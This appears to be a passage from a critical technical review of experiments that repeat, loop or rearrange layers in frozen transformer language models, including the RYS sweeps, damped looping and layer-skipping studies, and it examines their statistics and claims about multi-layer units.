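In the discussion, a commenter called 4bpp suggested that repeating layers can only break things, and that here it broke some habit that had been harming the model's reasoning since post-training, the later phase of training that shapes a model's behavior. 4bpp proposed testing this by deleting the same layers, which should also produce the gain if it comes from disrupting the habit. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this on Devstral.

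xlayn also found that different ways of repeating the layers had different effects. Two passes through a block helped mathematics, three helped emotional judgement, and the order 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16 made the model a specialist in mathematics. That last order is layer-wise repetition, which should not help if the layers form a unit. This is some evidence against units, but xlayn gave no scores for it. It also repeats layers 13 to 15, while the winning block has layers 12 to 14, so the difference could come from the choice of layers and not from their order.

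### One question in seventeen

xlayn also posted part of a sweep of Phi-4, a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters. It covers 38 blocks of three to six layers, each scored on mathematics, emotional judgement and a short reasoning probe. The reasoning scores move in steps of 5.88%, which means that the probe has 17 questions. The unaltered model already answered 16 of them correctly, so a repeat could gain only one question but could lose 16. Two blocks gained that question, 12 made no difference, and 24 lost one or two questions.

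The combined score in xlayn's table adds the changes in emotional judgement and reasoning but leaves out mathematics. No block changed the emotional score by more than 2.3 points, while one reasoning question counts for 5.88 points, so which block comes first depends on a single question. Block [6, 11) ranked first. These are the results for all four blocks that start at layer 6.

| Block | Change in mathematics | Change in emotional judgement | Reasoning questions correct |
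|---|---|---|---|
| None repeated | – | – | 16 of 17 |
| [6, 9) | +0.0401 | +1.21 | 16 of 17 |
| [6, 10) | +0.0720 | +1.88 | 15 of 17 |
| [6, 11) | +0.0762 | +1.13 | 17 of 17 |
| [6, 12) | +0.0287 | +0.90 | 16 of 17 |

A one-question change in the reasoning score is almost certainly noise, so it is weak evidence that [6, 11) has the sharp boundaries expected of a unit. The mathematics test is more informative because it gives partial credit. The mathematics gain grows until the block includes layer 10, then falls by more than half when layer 11 is added. If [6, 11) were a unit, adding layer 11 should remove nearly all of the gain, but more than a third remained.

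In xlayn's other main result, repeating the block [7, 10) in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the reasoning score from 76% to 94%. The probe has only 17 questions, so this is a rise from 13 correct answers to 16.

XpressAI's *Qwen3.8-27B*, released in August 2026, runs layers [16, 20) twice. In tests published with the release, it scored 11.76 points higher than the original model on a small reasoning probe, a gain of two questions in 17. On 1,006 cases from BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, it scored 0.60 points higher. It got 36 cases right that the original got wrong, and the reverse happened in 30. A fair coin tossed 66 times would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

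### Predicting the block from activations

Panuganti developed CircuitProbe to avoid sweeps altogether. It runs ten or more calibration texts through the unaltered model, with no layers repeated, and records how much each layer changes the residual stream. In April 2026, he estimated that a sweep takes 25 hours on a GPU, while CircuitProbe takes under five minutes on a CPU.

Write cₗ for the average size of the change at layer l. In the first few layers, cₗ can differ by a factor of 10 to 50 from one layer to the next. The stability score depends on the derivative of this quantity, which for a stack of layers is the difference

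cₗ₊₁ − cₗ.

The score is high where the difference is close to zero, meaning that adjacent layers change the stream by similar amounts. The anomaly score is high where cₗ is unusually large for the model, which tends to be in the last layers. CircuitProbe ranks candidate blocks by the higher of the two scores, and Panuganti advises testing the top three to five by repeating those blocks.

He concluded from nine models that useful blocks come in two kinds. He thinks that repeating an early "stability" block gives the model another chance to turn raw token vectors into a structured form, and that repeating a late "magnitude" block adds computation just before the output. But one score picks where the early layers settle down and the other picks where the late layers make large changes, and most transformers probably have both places, whether or not repeating them helps. A fairer test would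 also repeat middle blocks that score low on both measures, to check whether they help less.

Panuganti also found that the predictions hardly depend on the calibration texts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the predicted early block started at the same layer whether he used 10 texts or 50, and reasoning texts or general ones. In two models, the starting layers were the same for texts in English, Hindi, Chinese and French. He infers that pretraining fixes where reasoning happens, but the experiment only shows that the pattern of layer changes is stable. If general and reasoning texts lead to the same prediction, CircuitProbe is probably detecting a general feature of the stack, such as the end of early processing. The same objection applies to his finding that models with extra training in reasoning have their blocks in the same places as the models they came from.

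Only repeats can show whether a predicted block is useful. Panuganti checked CircuitProbe's predictions on models including Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and reports that the top ones always fell within two layers of the best block. This is less impressive than it sounds because his sweeps moved the block five layers at a time, so almost any layer CircuitProbe picked would be within two layers of a tested starting point. A stack of about 30 layers has only about six such points, so a random guess would land near the best one about once in six tries.

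Panuganti's Phi-4 figures match xlayn's table exactly and appear to come from it. He writes that repeating the early block, layers 6–11, added 5.88% in reasoning and 7.6% in mathematics. Those are the results for [6, 11), which ends at layer 10. With layer 11 included, the reasoning gain disappears and the mathematics gain is 2.9 points. CircuitProbe predicted [33, 39) as the late block, but the results he gives for it, a gain of 5.88% in reasoning and a loss of 3.96% in mathematics, belong to [33, 37). xlayn's table has no entry for [33, 39), and repeating [33, 38) led to one fewer correct reasoning answer. CircuitProbe's ranking was also inexact, placing the best block fourth for TinyLlama, a small Llama-type model, and sixth of 114 for Phi-4.

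Panuganti also claims that repetition helps small models and harms large ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, he found gains in models of up to 3 billion parameters and losses at 7 billion. The gains on his 250-question benchmark were between 0.4% and 4.8%, which is one to twelve questions if he means percentage points. He nevertheless tells practitioners to expect 2–10%. By his rule, repetition should also harm Phi-4, but he presents that model as a success.

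### Single layers in small models

The Austin's Nerdy Things blog post *One Layer, +12%* covers Qwen3-4B, whose size falls between those two. It reports scores on Ng's two 16-question probes for all 666 blocks and for the unaltered model. The unaltered model scored 0.305 in mathematics and 0.749 in emotional judgement, for a total of 1.054.

Repeating layer 21 alone added 0.126 to that sum. Repeating layers 21 and 22 added 0.138, and repeating the best block, [14, 36), added 0.148 but required 22 extra layers. The blogger counts 14 of the 35 single-layer repeats as useful. That count proves little, because about half of the 35 would beat the original if repeating a layer only added noise. The positions are better evidence, since seven of the eight best layers lie between 17 and 26, which is unlikely to be luck. Gradual refinement, unlike a theory of multi-layer units, predicts gains like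 these from most middle layers.

The blogger thinks larger models are different because their layers are more specialised, so several must run together. As evidence, the post compares layer 21 of the 4B model with layer 33 of Ng's Qwen3.5-27B. It gives layer 33's gain as 1.5%, but that figure appears to be the extra computation. Layer 33 produced 87% of the best gain in Ng's final comparison, and layer 21 produced 85% of the best gain in the 4B model, so the two models look almost the same on this measure.

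The block [14, 36) scored highest, which doesn't fit the blogger's own account of what the layers do. In that account, the layers from 30 onwards convert the model's result back into words and produce garbage when repeated, yet [14, 36) repeats all of them. Perhaps repeating the late layers works when the repeated block starts early enough. Or the result may have been partly luck, since it was the best of 667 configurations tested on 32 questions.

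Academic researchers had already tested single layers in still smaller models. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) used four models from Pythia, an open research family, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They repeated one layer at a time, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies, and scored each altered model on ten reasoning tasks. They describe the copied layers as multihead self-attention layers, which, taken literally, excludes the feed-forward network.

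The first layers were the best to repeat. Adding one copy of a layer from the first 10% of the stack raised scores by 8.8% on average. Copying middle layers gave mixed results, and copying late layers mostly lowered scores. These gains are relative, so an 8.8% gain on a score of 0.25 adds only about 0.02. In a brief check on two larger models, copying the first layer raised scores by 8.4% for Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect varied more between tasks than between model sizes.

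The main doubt about the Devstral result does not apply to this study. Eyal and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer choices rather than reading an answer from its text, so the repeat could not have improved the score by fixing the format. The Pythia models were also base models without post-training, so 4bpp's explanation can't account for their gains. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small network to mix the outputs of a layer and its copy. The network learned to use almost only the copy for the earliest layers and gave the copy much less weight for deeper layers.

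Ng, by contrast, found that repeating the very first layers harmed the model. The two findings may be compatible, because Eyal and colleagues never repeated a block of several layers. In the 4B sweep, repeating layer 2 or layer 5 alone helped, but repeating layer 3 seriously damaged the model, and repeating wide blocks that started before layer 5 made it produce garbage.

### Location, width and size

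*RYS on small language models* (undated) reports sweeps of two more small models. In Qwen3-0.6B, repeating the chosen block raised the mathematics score by 6.3% and left the other probe scores about the same. In Qwen3-1.7B, it raised mathematics by 9.1% and lowered reasoning by 6%, which would again be one question in 17. The page labels the blocks 10–13 and 7–10, but each model grew by only three layers, so the blocks must be [10, 13) and [7, 10).

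The table gives the repeat that each study singled out, with its position as a share of the model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Repeated block | Position | Probes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 80 | [45, 52) | 56–65% | Mathematics, emotional judgement |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | [26, 34) | 41–53% | Mathematics, emotional judgement |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | [21, 22) | 58–61% | Mathematics, emotional judgement |
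| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | [7, 10) | 11–16% | Includes reasoning |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 40 | [12, 15) | 30–38% | Includes reasoning |
| Phi-4 | 40 | [6, 11) | 15–28% | Includes reasoning |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | [7, 10) | 25–36% | Includes reasoning |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | [10, 13) | 36–46% | Includes reasoning |
| Pythia, 70M–1B | 6–24 | One early layer | First 10% | Ten multiple-choice tasks |

At first sight, the block's position depends more on the probes than on the size of the model. Ng's two probes alone led to blocks around the middle or just past it, while every sweep that added a reasoning probe led to a block that ends before the halfway point. xlayn saw something similar within one model, Devstral. A block chosen by mathematics and emotional judgement did not improve the model overall, but one chosen after adding the reasoning probe did.

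But xlayn's Phi-4 sweep scored every block on all three probes, and the best block was [6, 11) for mathematics and [6, 10) for emotional judgement. Selecting by Ng's two probes alone would also have given an early block in Phi-4, so the contrast in the table may come from the models rather than the probes.

Austin's Nerdy Things reports that the best region in Qwen3-4B changes with the task, though it used only 16 questions per task. Gains in emotional judgement were concentrated around layers 7 to 16, while gains in mathematics ran from the middle of the stack to the upper layers. If the best region does change with the task within one model, the stack probably does not have one fixed set of divisions. Overlapping circuits, which a commenter called taliesinb proposed to explain xlayn's results, would produce this pattern. Results from Phi-4 give the idea little support, since the model's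 best blocks for the same two tasks differ by a single layer.

The widths of the best blocks are weak evidence that smaller models have smaller units. xlayn drew that conclusion because Devstral's block has three layers and the block in Ng's 72B model has seven, but Phi-4 is smaller than Devstral and its best block has five. The range of widths searched also limits the results. xlayn's Phi-4 sweep tried no block shorter than three layers, and Eyal and colleagues tried none longer than one.

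Ng expects clearer divisions in larger models, but Panuganti found that repetition made larger models perform worse. Those losses could be real without large models being unsuitable for repetition. One possible reason is that a strong model that already gets most questions right, as Phi-4 did with 16 out of 17, can improve only slightly but can get much worse.

The other is that he may have repeated the wrong layers. CircuitProbe places the early block of Qwen models at 21–25% of the depth, whereas Ng's block in Qwen2-72B starts at 56%. A loss at 7 billion parameters would then show that an early or late block is a bad choice in that model, but not that a middle block is. The gains that Eyal and colleagues found at 6.9 and 8 billion parameters also count against a general rule that larger models lose, though they came from copying only the first layer.

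Numerical precision and prompting could explain some of the remaining differences. Ng's copy of Qwen2-72B and xlayn's copy of Phi-4 were quantised, while the 4B sweep used 16-bit weights. The blogger warns that repeating layers could amplify a quantised model's rounding errors. Hobbyists mostly quantise models that are too large for their graphics cards, so these errors could make large models look less tolerant of repetition than they are. The 4B model also had to answer without reasoning first, whereas Devstral could write out its reasoning on the logic task. A repeated block that helps a model answer immediately may add little when the model can write out its steps.

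## Controlled looping of frozen models

In all of these sweeps, the repeated block ran at full strength on its second pass. Damped looping uses smaller steps, so the residual stream leaves the block close to where one normal pass would have left it. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on frozen models from seven families and reported gains of up to 2.64 points. They also compared block-wise with layer-wise repetition, which Ng had not done.

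### Smaller steps

As before, one pass through a block takes the stream from x to x + F(x). Chen and colleagues treat this as one step of Euler's method, which approximates a smooth curve by a series of short straight lines. Suppose that the stream moves continuously at the rate

dx/dt = F(x).

An Euler step of size h replaces x with x + h·F(x). A normal pass is then a single step of size 1, from t = 0 to t = 1. A plain repeat takes another full step and ends near t = 2, but in training the later layers only ever received the stream at t = 1. To avoid overshooting, Chen and colleagues divide the original interval into K steps of size 1/K:

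xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K)·F(xₖ).

The block still runs K times, so damping saves no computation.

To see the difference, suppose the stream is a single number x that starts at 1. Let F(x) = 0.5·(3 − x), so that a pass moves x halfway towards 3.

- One normal pass adds 1 and gives 2.
- A plain repeat then adds another 0.5 and gives 2.5.
- With two half-steps, the first adds 0.5 and gives 1.5. There F is 0.75, so the second adds 0.375 and gives 1.875.

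The later layers received 2 in training. The damped loop misses that by 0.125 and the plain repeat by 0.5.

The expansion used earlier for plain repeats gives the general result. Two half-steps produce approximately

x + F(x) + ¼J·F(x),

whereas a plain repeat produces x + 2F(x) + J·F(x). Damping removes the doubling and keeps a quarter of the term in which the block responds to its own output. So if a damped loop of this kind improves a model, the reason can't be that the block's contribution was correct but too weak.

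The step-size view explains why damping does less harm than plain repetition, but not why damping should help. On the exact curve, x reaches about 1.79 at t = 1, so finer steps move the example further from the 2 that later layers received in training. Damping also made Chen and colleagues' toy network less accurate, though by much less than plain repetition did. The network's average squared error was 0.015 normally, 2.88 with a plain repeat, and 0.36 with two smaller steps, which is 24 times the normal error.

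Chen and colleagues tried three numerical methods more accurate than Euler's on Qwen3-1.7B, and all scored between 0.65 and 0.92 points below the simple damped loop. These methods should have scored higher if the exact curve were the right target. Chen and colleagues concluded that the block does not behave like a smooth curve. It is probably safer to think of damping as a way to keep the change small.

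*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* keeps the change small by averaging. Write h₀ for the ordinary state at the edge of the loop and h₁, h₂ and so on for the states that later passes produce. After t passes, the simplest rule sets the stream to

(h₀ + h₁ + … + hₜ)/(t + 1),

and the next pass starts from that average. Two other rules mix only the newest state with h₀, or give each state a weight according to its similarity to h₀. The definition of h₀ is ambiguous. If it is the block's normal output, one extra pass gives x + F(x) + ½F(x + F(x)), or roughly x + 1.5F(x). Amplification could then still explain part of any gain, which is not true of Chen and colleagues' method.

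### Plain and damped results

Plain repetition did badly in these studies, especially with more than two passes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, running a block of Qwen3-0.6B four times lowered the average score on 16 tasks by 10.21 points, and running a block of Qwen3-1.7B six times lowered it by 17.71 points. In *Inner Loop Inference*, three plain passes through any block left Gemma 2 2B scoring below the unaltered model on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Ng also found that third passes did not help.

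Results from running a block only twice are mixed. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran the block [13, 20) of Qwen3-8B twice without damping, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. But Westerhoff and colleagues improved the same model's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, through plain repetition of layers 18–22. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also reports gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers.

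Chen and colleagues report a gain of 0.51 for two plain passes in Qwen3-1.7B, close to the 0.55 for the damped version. The 0.51 may be mislabelled, because they give the same gain elsewhere for the damped loop on that block. In a related test, they took two full steps but rescaled the stream to a fixed length each time, and the model scored 3.3 points below the unlooped one.

The largest damped gain was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 57.14% to 59.79% with three steps through the block [15, 19). The test has about 12,000 questions, so sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. The same model gained 2.01 points on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that is only nine of 448 questions.

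Chen and colleagues describe their method as a single recipe with no tuning for each model and benchmark, but their appendix describes a search over the block's position and width, the number of steps and the update rule, covering about 720 combinations for 45 pairs of model and benchmark. As with Ng's sweeps, the best of many noisy scores overestimates the true performance on average. The MMLU-Pro gain also falls from 2.64 to 1.00 when the looped layers store different intermediate results for attention.

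The test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is fairer because the block [22, 25) was fixed in advance. Two damped steps improved eight of 19 tasks, none by more than 1.14 points, which is weak support for a general benefit.

The gains in *Inner Loop Inference* are smaller still. The researchers used WinoGrande to choose one block per model, then looped that block on all six benchmarks. With the simple average, the two Gemma 2 models improved in 10 of 12 comparisons, by at most 0.98 points, while Llama 3 8B improved in 2 of 5. The largest gain under any rule was 1.36 points on GSM8K, where each score had a standard error of about 1.2. No single result is convincing, but the consistency of the Gemma gains is some evidence of a real effect.

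A control experiment replaced the change from the loop with random noise of the same size. Scores mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, so the direction of the loop's change seems to matter. But changes of this size disturb a model very little. Gemma 2 9B's scores moved by at most 0.26 points under the noise, so a block can tolerate damped looping without being a natural place to loop.

### How wide the block can be

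Chen and colleagues also varied the width of the looped block in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 28-layer model, using two damped steps each time. The table gives the change in the 16-task average.

| Layers looped | Block | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [14, 15) | +0.18 |
| 2 | [13, 15) | +0.06 |
| 3 | [13, 16) | +0.21 |
| 4 | [12, 16) | +0.55 |
| 6 | [11, 17) | −0.82 |
| 12 | [8, 20) | −0.63 |
| 28 | [0, 28) | −27.73 |

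Looping four layers gives the largest gain, and widening the block to six turns the gain into a loss. This initially seems to fit Ng's hypothesis. If [12, 16) were a unit, looping only part of it should have little effect, and any extension should remove the gain.

However, the table can't establish that. Going from four layers to six adds one layer at each end, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Nobody tested [11, 16) or [12, 17), the blocks whose results the hypothesis predicts. Twelve layers also did slightly better than six, which is odd if crossing the edges of a unit causes harm.

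The differences among the narrow blocks are also too small to trust. Chen and colleagues found that looping [7, 11) in the same model gained 0.92 points on the 16 tasks but lost 1.38 on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. They warn against relying on the 16-task average for differences below one point, and four layers beat three by only 0.34. Four layers also beat three in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, but three beat four in Qwen3-0.6B.

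The results for Qwen3-0.6B-Base are harder to reconcile with sharp edges. Several four-layer blocks beat the unlooped model there:

| Block | Change in points |
|---|---|
| [3, 7) | +0.46 |
| [6, 10) | +0.85 |
| [7, 11) | +0.66 |
| [8, 12) | +1.33 |
| [9, 13) | +0.36 |
| [14, 18) | +0.86 |

The four blocks from [6, 10) to [9, 13) are each shifted one layer from the last, and all four gained. Under Panuganti's version of the hypothesis, at most one should have gained. The separate gain at [14, 18) could come from a second unit, but that would not explain why the shifts near layer 8 make so little difference. These scores have the same weakness as the others, since [8, 12), the best of them, lost 1.21 points on MMLU.

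In larger models, looping also helped for many choices of block. On the 16 tasks, it improved Qwen3-1.7B for 9 of 17 four-layer blocks and Qwen3-4B for 13 of 16. The first count is about what chance would produce. The second is higher, but all 16 blocks are compared with the same score from the unlooped model, so if that score was low by chance, every block would look better than it is.

### Block-wise against layer-wise

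If a block must run as a whole, looping it block-wise (A B A B) should help and looping it layer-wise (A A B B) should not. In dense models, which use all of their weights for every token, Chen and colleagues found that the two orders gave broadly similar results. With two damped steps through layers [12, 16), Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 55.60 without a loop, 56.11 with the block-wise loop and 56.35 with the layer-wise loop.

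The layer-wise order's small lead did not extend to MMLU, where Chen and colleagues report a loss of 0.48 points. In Qwen3-0.6B, however, their best setting that passed the MMLU check was layer-wise. It used an update rule that carries some of the previous step into the next, and gained 0.56 points on the 16 tasks and 0.13 on MMLU.

Scores fell with more than two layer-wise steps. Chen and colleagues call three steps catastrophic because a layer-wise loop in Qwen3-4B scored 5 points below a block-wise loop on the 16 tasks, but the two runs also used different update rules. With ordinary damping, three layer-wise steps left Qwen3-1.7B only about 0.3 points below the unlooped model, so the update rule may account for much of the 5-point gap.

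Layer-wise looping had a clearer advantage in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token. Under block-wise looping, the stream changes between visits to a layer, so the gating network may pick different experts each time. Chen and colleagues think that these changes add up to noise, and that repeating each layer immediately with the same experts avoids it. In their main comparison, on Qwen1.5-MoE and Moonlight-16B, layer-wise looping did better in seven of nine cases. It raised Moonlight's GPQA-Main score by 0.90 points, while block-wise looping lowered it by 2.00.

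It is unclear whether both kinds of loop ran for the same number of steps in this comparison, because the caption gives three for block-wise loops and two for layer-wise ones, while the column headings give three for both. Nine of the 13 mixture-of-experts results in the full list of best settings also use block-wise looping. One of the nine is a gain of 2.30 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the same model, block and number of steps that gained only 0.17 in the main comparison. The routing explanation is plausible, but these figures don't establish that layer-wise looping is necessary.

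Taken at face value, the dense results contradict the claim that a block helps only when it runs whole. Damping weakens that conclusion, because it shrinks the difference between the two orders. Let layer A add a(x) and layer B add b(x), as before. For plain repeats, the block-wise result minus the layer-wise result was approximately

Jₐ·b(x) − J_b·a(x).

With two half-steps, the same calculation gives

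¼(Jₐ·b(x) + J_b·a(x)).

Each term has a quarter of its former weight, so similar scores are likely even if the layers depend on each other. A simpler reason to expect similar scores is that layer A finishes a damped layer-wise loop close to its normal output, so B receives much the same input as it did in training. The whole sequence still resembles one ordinary pass through A and B, so a real unit could still work when its layers are looped separately.

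The damped block-wise loop isn't a fair test of Ng's recipe either. Ng's second pass starts from the full output of the first. With two half-steps, the second starts midway between the block's input and its output, so it lacks the complete result that a unit may need before it can run again.

So Chen and colleagues have shown that damped loops can produce their small gains without running the block as a whole, but they have not shown the same for the plain repeats that Ng used. Results from models that learned to loop can't settle this, because their weights could adapt to whichever order was used in training. For example, in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found block-wise looping reliable in their larger models, but they trained those models from scratch.

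### Comparing a loop with its twin

Even a real gain does not show that a loop adds useful reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron point out that previous studies usually compared a looped model only with the model it came from. They also compare the looped model with a matched twin, which has the same training on the same data but no loop, and with the best unlooped use of the same amount of computation, such as a longer answer or a larger model.

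A looped frozen model can be compared directly with the original model. A damped loop in Qwen3-8B raised GSM8K from 89.4% to 91.4% (p = 0.06) and MATH-500 from 76.0% to 76.6% (p = 0.74). Neither gain meets the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The loop increased compute per token by about 25%. Unaltered Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the looped 8B model and scored 80.2% on MATH-500, clearly better than the looped model.

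They also trained loops into Qwen3.5 base models while fine-tuning them to reason. These loops used plain repetition, since training could adapt the model to it.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Twin | Looped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 100 million | 44.2 | 48.3 | <0.001 |
| 4B | 100 million | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| 9B | 100 million | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |
| 4B | 400–464 million | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.98 |
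| 9B | 400–464 million | 67.6 | 66.3 | 0.16 |

The first three rows average GSM8K and MATH-500, and the last two add three harder tests. Only the smallest model gained. Easy tests don't explain why the others didn't, because the 9B model beat the 4B model by 6 to 13 points on the three harder ones. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate that the loop in the 4B model would have had to add about 2.5 points to justify its computation, and their 95% interval for its effect is ±1.1 points.

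Part of the 0.8B model's gain came from finishing more of its answers. Small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, and the looped model did so less. A rule that stops the reasoning shortly before the limit and makes the model answer raised the unlooped model's score from about 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the loop gave. With the rule applied to both models, the looped model still scored higher at equal computation, 57.3% to 54.8%. With three times the fine-tuning as well, it scored 64.1% to the unlooped model's 60.2%. The loop therefore did more than help the model finish, at least at this size.

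With continued pretraining of the 0.8B model, the looped version overtook its twin at predicting text after about 0.5 billion tokens. At 5 billion tokens, the twin needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the looped version. But training the looped version took 1.25 times as much computation, measured in layer passes, so it still did worse than the twin at equal computation by that measure.

Sukthanker and Cameron briefly trained Qwen3-8B, on 33 million tokens, with loops in different places. After training, the carefully chosen block was no longer clearly better than shifted blocks or a random structure using the same compute on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. It led on two other benchmarks, but only its lead over the random structure was significant. If the best location marked a complete reasoning operation, one might expect its advantage to survive such brief training. The loss of a clear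 advantage on the first three benchmarks suggests that location matters in a frozen model mostly because some layers tolerate unfamiliar input better than others.

The pattern across sizes also conflicts with Ng's expectation that larger models have clearer divisions and so benefit more. But none of these loops used a block that a plain sweep had identified as a unit, so they don't test that expectation directly.

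### A broad region in the middle

Chen and colleagues propose a mid-depth rule that the best block is centred at 0.45–0.60 of the model's depth. Seven of their nine models fit this rule, but their search mostly considered centres between 0.40 and 0.70, and the proposed band covers half of that range. If the nine best centres fell at random in the searched range, seven or more would land in the band about 9% of the time. When they scored four-layer blocks over a wider range of depths, the best ones in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B were centred at about a third of the depth, although both blocks then failed on MMLU.

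Sukthanker and Cameron have better evidence for the rule. They tested all 224 blocks of two to eight layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, using different numbers of steps and strengths of damping, for a total of 2,016 configurations. To avoid choosing by benchmark answers, they measured how well each altered model predicted held-out text. They first adjusted every model's confidence to its best level, because a loop can improve the raw measure just by making an overconfident model less certain. Across 26 searches with different models and settings, the best blocks were centred at 0.47 ± 0.03 of the depth.

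They then looped a seven-layer block at different positions in Qwen3-8B, shifting its start by two layers each time, and measured accuracy on three benchmarks. Accuracy followed an inverted U as the block started later in the model. It collapsed when the block started in the first seven layers, even with damping. Blocks that started between layers 8 and 16 improved accuracy, and later ones either made no difference or reduced it.

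The lower limit of this region agrees with the boundary that Westerhoff and colleagues found at layer 6 of the same model using plain repeats and skips. The hypothesis requires edges that recur under different interventions, but this edge separates the early layers from all later ones, which the view with a few broad stages also predicts. The best positions inside the region do not recur. Westerhoff and colleagues got their best results with layers 18–22, while the best damped block was [13, 20), which seriously hurt performance on MATH-500 when repeated plainly.

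The Qwen3.5 base models are an exception to this rule. In these models, the same kind of search selected early layers, [1, 9) at 4B and [0, 8) at 9B, and predicted that blocks starting at layers 13–20 would do harm. Yet Ng's best blocks in Qwen3.5-27B were near the middle. Size, post-training or the scoring method could explain the difference, but a fixed fraction of depth doesn't locate a unit in every model.

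These profiles look much more like one broad tolerant region than a row of units with edges. They are good evidence about where a frozen model tolerates extra computation, but weaker evidence about whether that region has smaller divisions, because damping blurs edges by design and moving a seven-layer block two layers at a time can't reveal a one-layer boundary. The best candidate for such a boundary is still the loss in Qwen3-1.7B when the looped block grows from four layers to six. Looping [11, 16) and [12, 17) separately, with and without damping, would show whether either added layer causes it.

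## Skipping, swapping and rerouting layers

Unlike damping, deleting layers does not blur the edges of a block. Deletion can also test the prediction that removing half of a unit hurts performance at least as much as removing all of it on tasks that don't need the unit's operation.

None of the studies described here was designed to make that comparison. The closest figures come from research on pruning, which means deleting layers so that a model takes less compute to run. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed sets of layers from frozen models and measured perplexity on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Some of the sets are nested runs of neighbouring layers, so they show how perplexity changes as the run of removed layers gets longer.

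| Model | Longest run removed | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17–21 | +2.5% | +7.3% | +11.2% | +46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7–11 | +9.2% | – | +39.1% | +84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22–26 | +9.2% | – | +40.3% | +85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1–3 | +23.0% | +422.8% | +111.8% | – |

In the first three rows, every larger gap did more damage, as most of the rival views predict. The jump in the first row seems to depend on how many layers are missing from this region, not on any particular layer, such as 20 or 21. Removing a different set of five layers, 15 and 17 to 20, did almost the same damage (45.4%), while removing only 15 and 20 did much less (3.7%).

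In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, by contrast, removing layers 1 and 2 raised perplexity by 422.8%, but removing layer 3 as well reduced the increase to 111.8%. Layer 3 apparently does harm when layers 1 and 2 are missing, which is the kind of dependence a unit requires. However, this is one measurement on a badly damaged model, and removing layer 1 alone raised perplexity much less than removing all three. These layers also belong to the input stage, where nobody disputes that layer order matters.

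The middle rows are a weak test of the hypothesis for another reason. Garcia chose those layers because they had scored as redundant on various measures, so they may be especially unlikely to perform an important operation. Ordinary text also draws on many operations at once, and the prediction about halves holds only for tasks that don't need the deleted operation.

### Earlier results on frozen models

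Two studies from 2024 found that a transformer's middle layers tolerate a lot of rearrangement. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then compared the models' predictions on a million tokens of text. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly withstood that swap.

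They also applied the model's final step to the stream after every layer, which gives a provisional prediction at each depth. From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages:

1. Detokenization. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates more on the previous five tokens than it does later.
2. Feature engineering. The following layers, up to about the middle, build a richer description of the text, but the provisional prediction hardly improves.
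3. Prediction ensembling. From about halfway, many neurons each raise the probability of certain next tokens, somewhat like a vote.
4. Residual sharpening. In the last layers, neurons that lower probabilities outnumber those that raise them, and they remove leftover features that would add noise to the prediction.

The stages describe averages over many tokens, and more than one can happen at the same depth. Lad and colleagues never moved or deleted more than two layers at once, so their experiments could not have found a multi-layer unit. The experiments do show that adjacent middle layers can usually be swapped with little harm, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each layer performs one step in a fixed sequence.

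In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged many layers at a time. They compared the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or none. In this analogy, all the painters can work on the same canvas, so changing their order spoils the picture only gradually. To test this, they took a window of layers around the centre of the 32-layer Llama2-7B and widened it step by step. They skipped the layers inside it, reversed them, shuffled them, ran them in parallel, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer.

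Shuffling or reversing the middle layers did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contributed something useful in the wrong order. Replacing them with copies of one layer did by far the most damage. Sun and colleagues concluded that middle layers share a format but perform different functions. This is plausible, but the result with copies doesn't prove it, because the damage could also come from adding the same layer's contribution many times. In their measurements, the repeated layer pushed the residual stream further and further from its normal state.

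Under most of these changes, scores on reasoning tasks (GSM8K and the ARC science questions) fell faster than scores on commonsense tasks. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but multiplied 16.50 by 3 and got 50.50. Arithmetic is a good place to look for ordered multi-step operations, if the stack contains any. But the windows were always centred on the middle of the stack, so the experiment can't show where such an operation would start or end.

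One of the stranger results has a simple explanation. When Sun and colleagues ran M layers in parallel, they averaged the outputs, and the stream became

x + (1/M)·(g₁(x) + … + g_M(x)).

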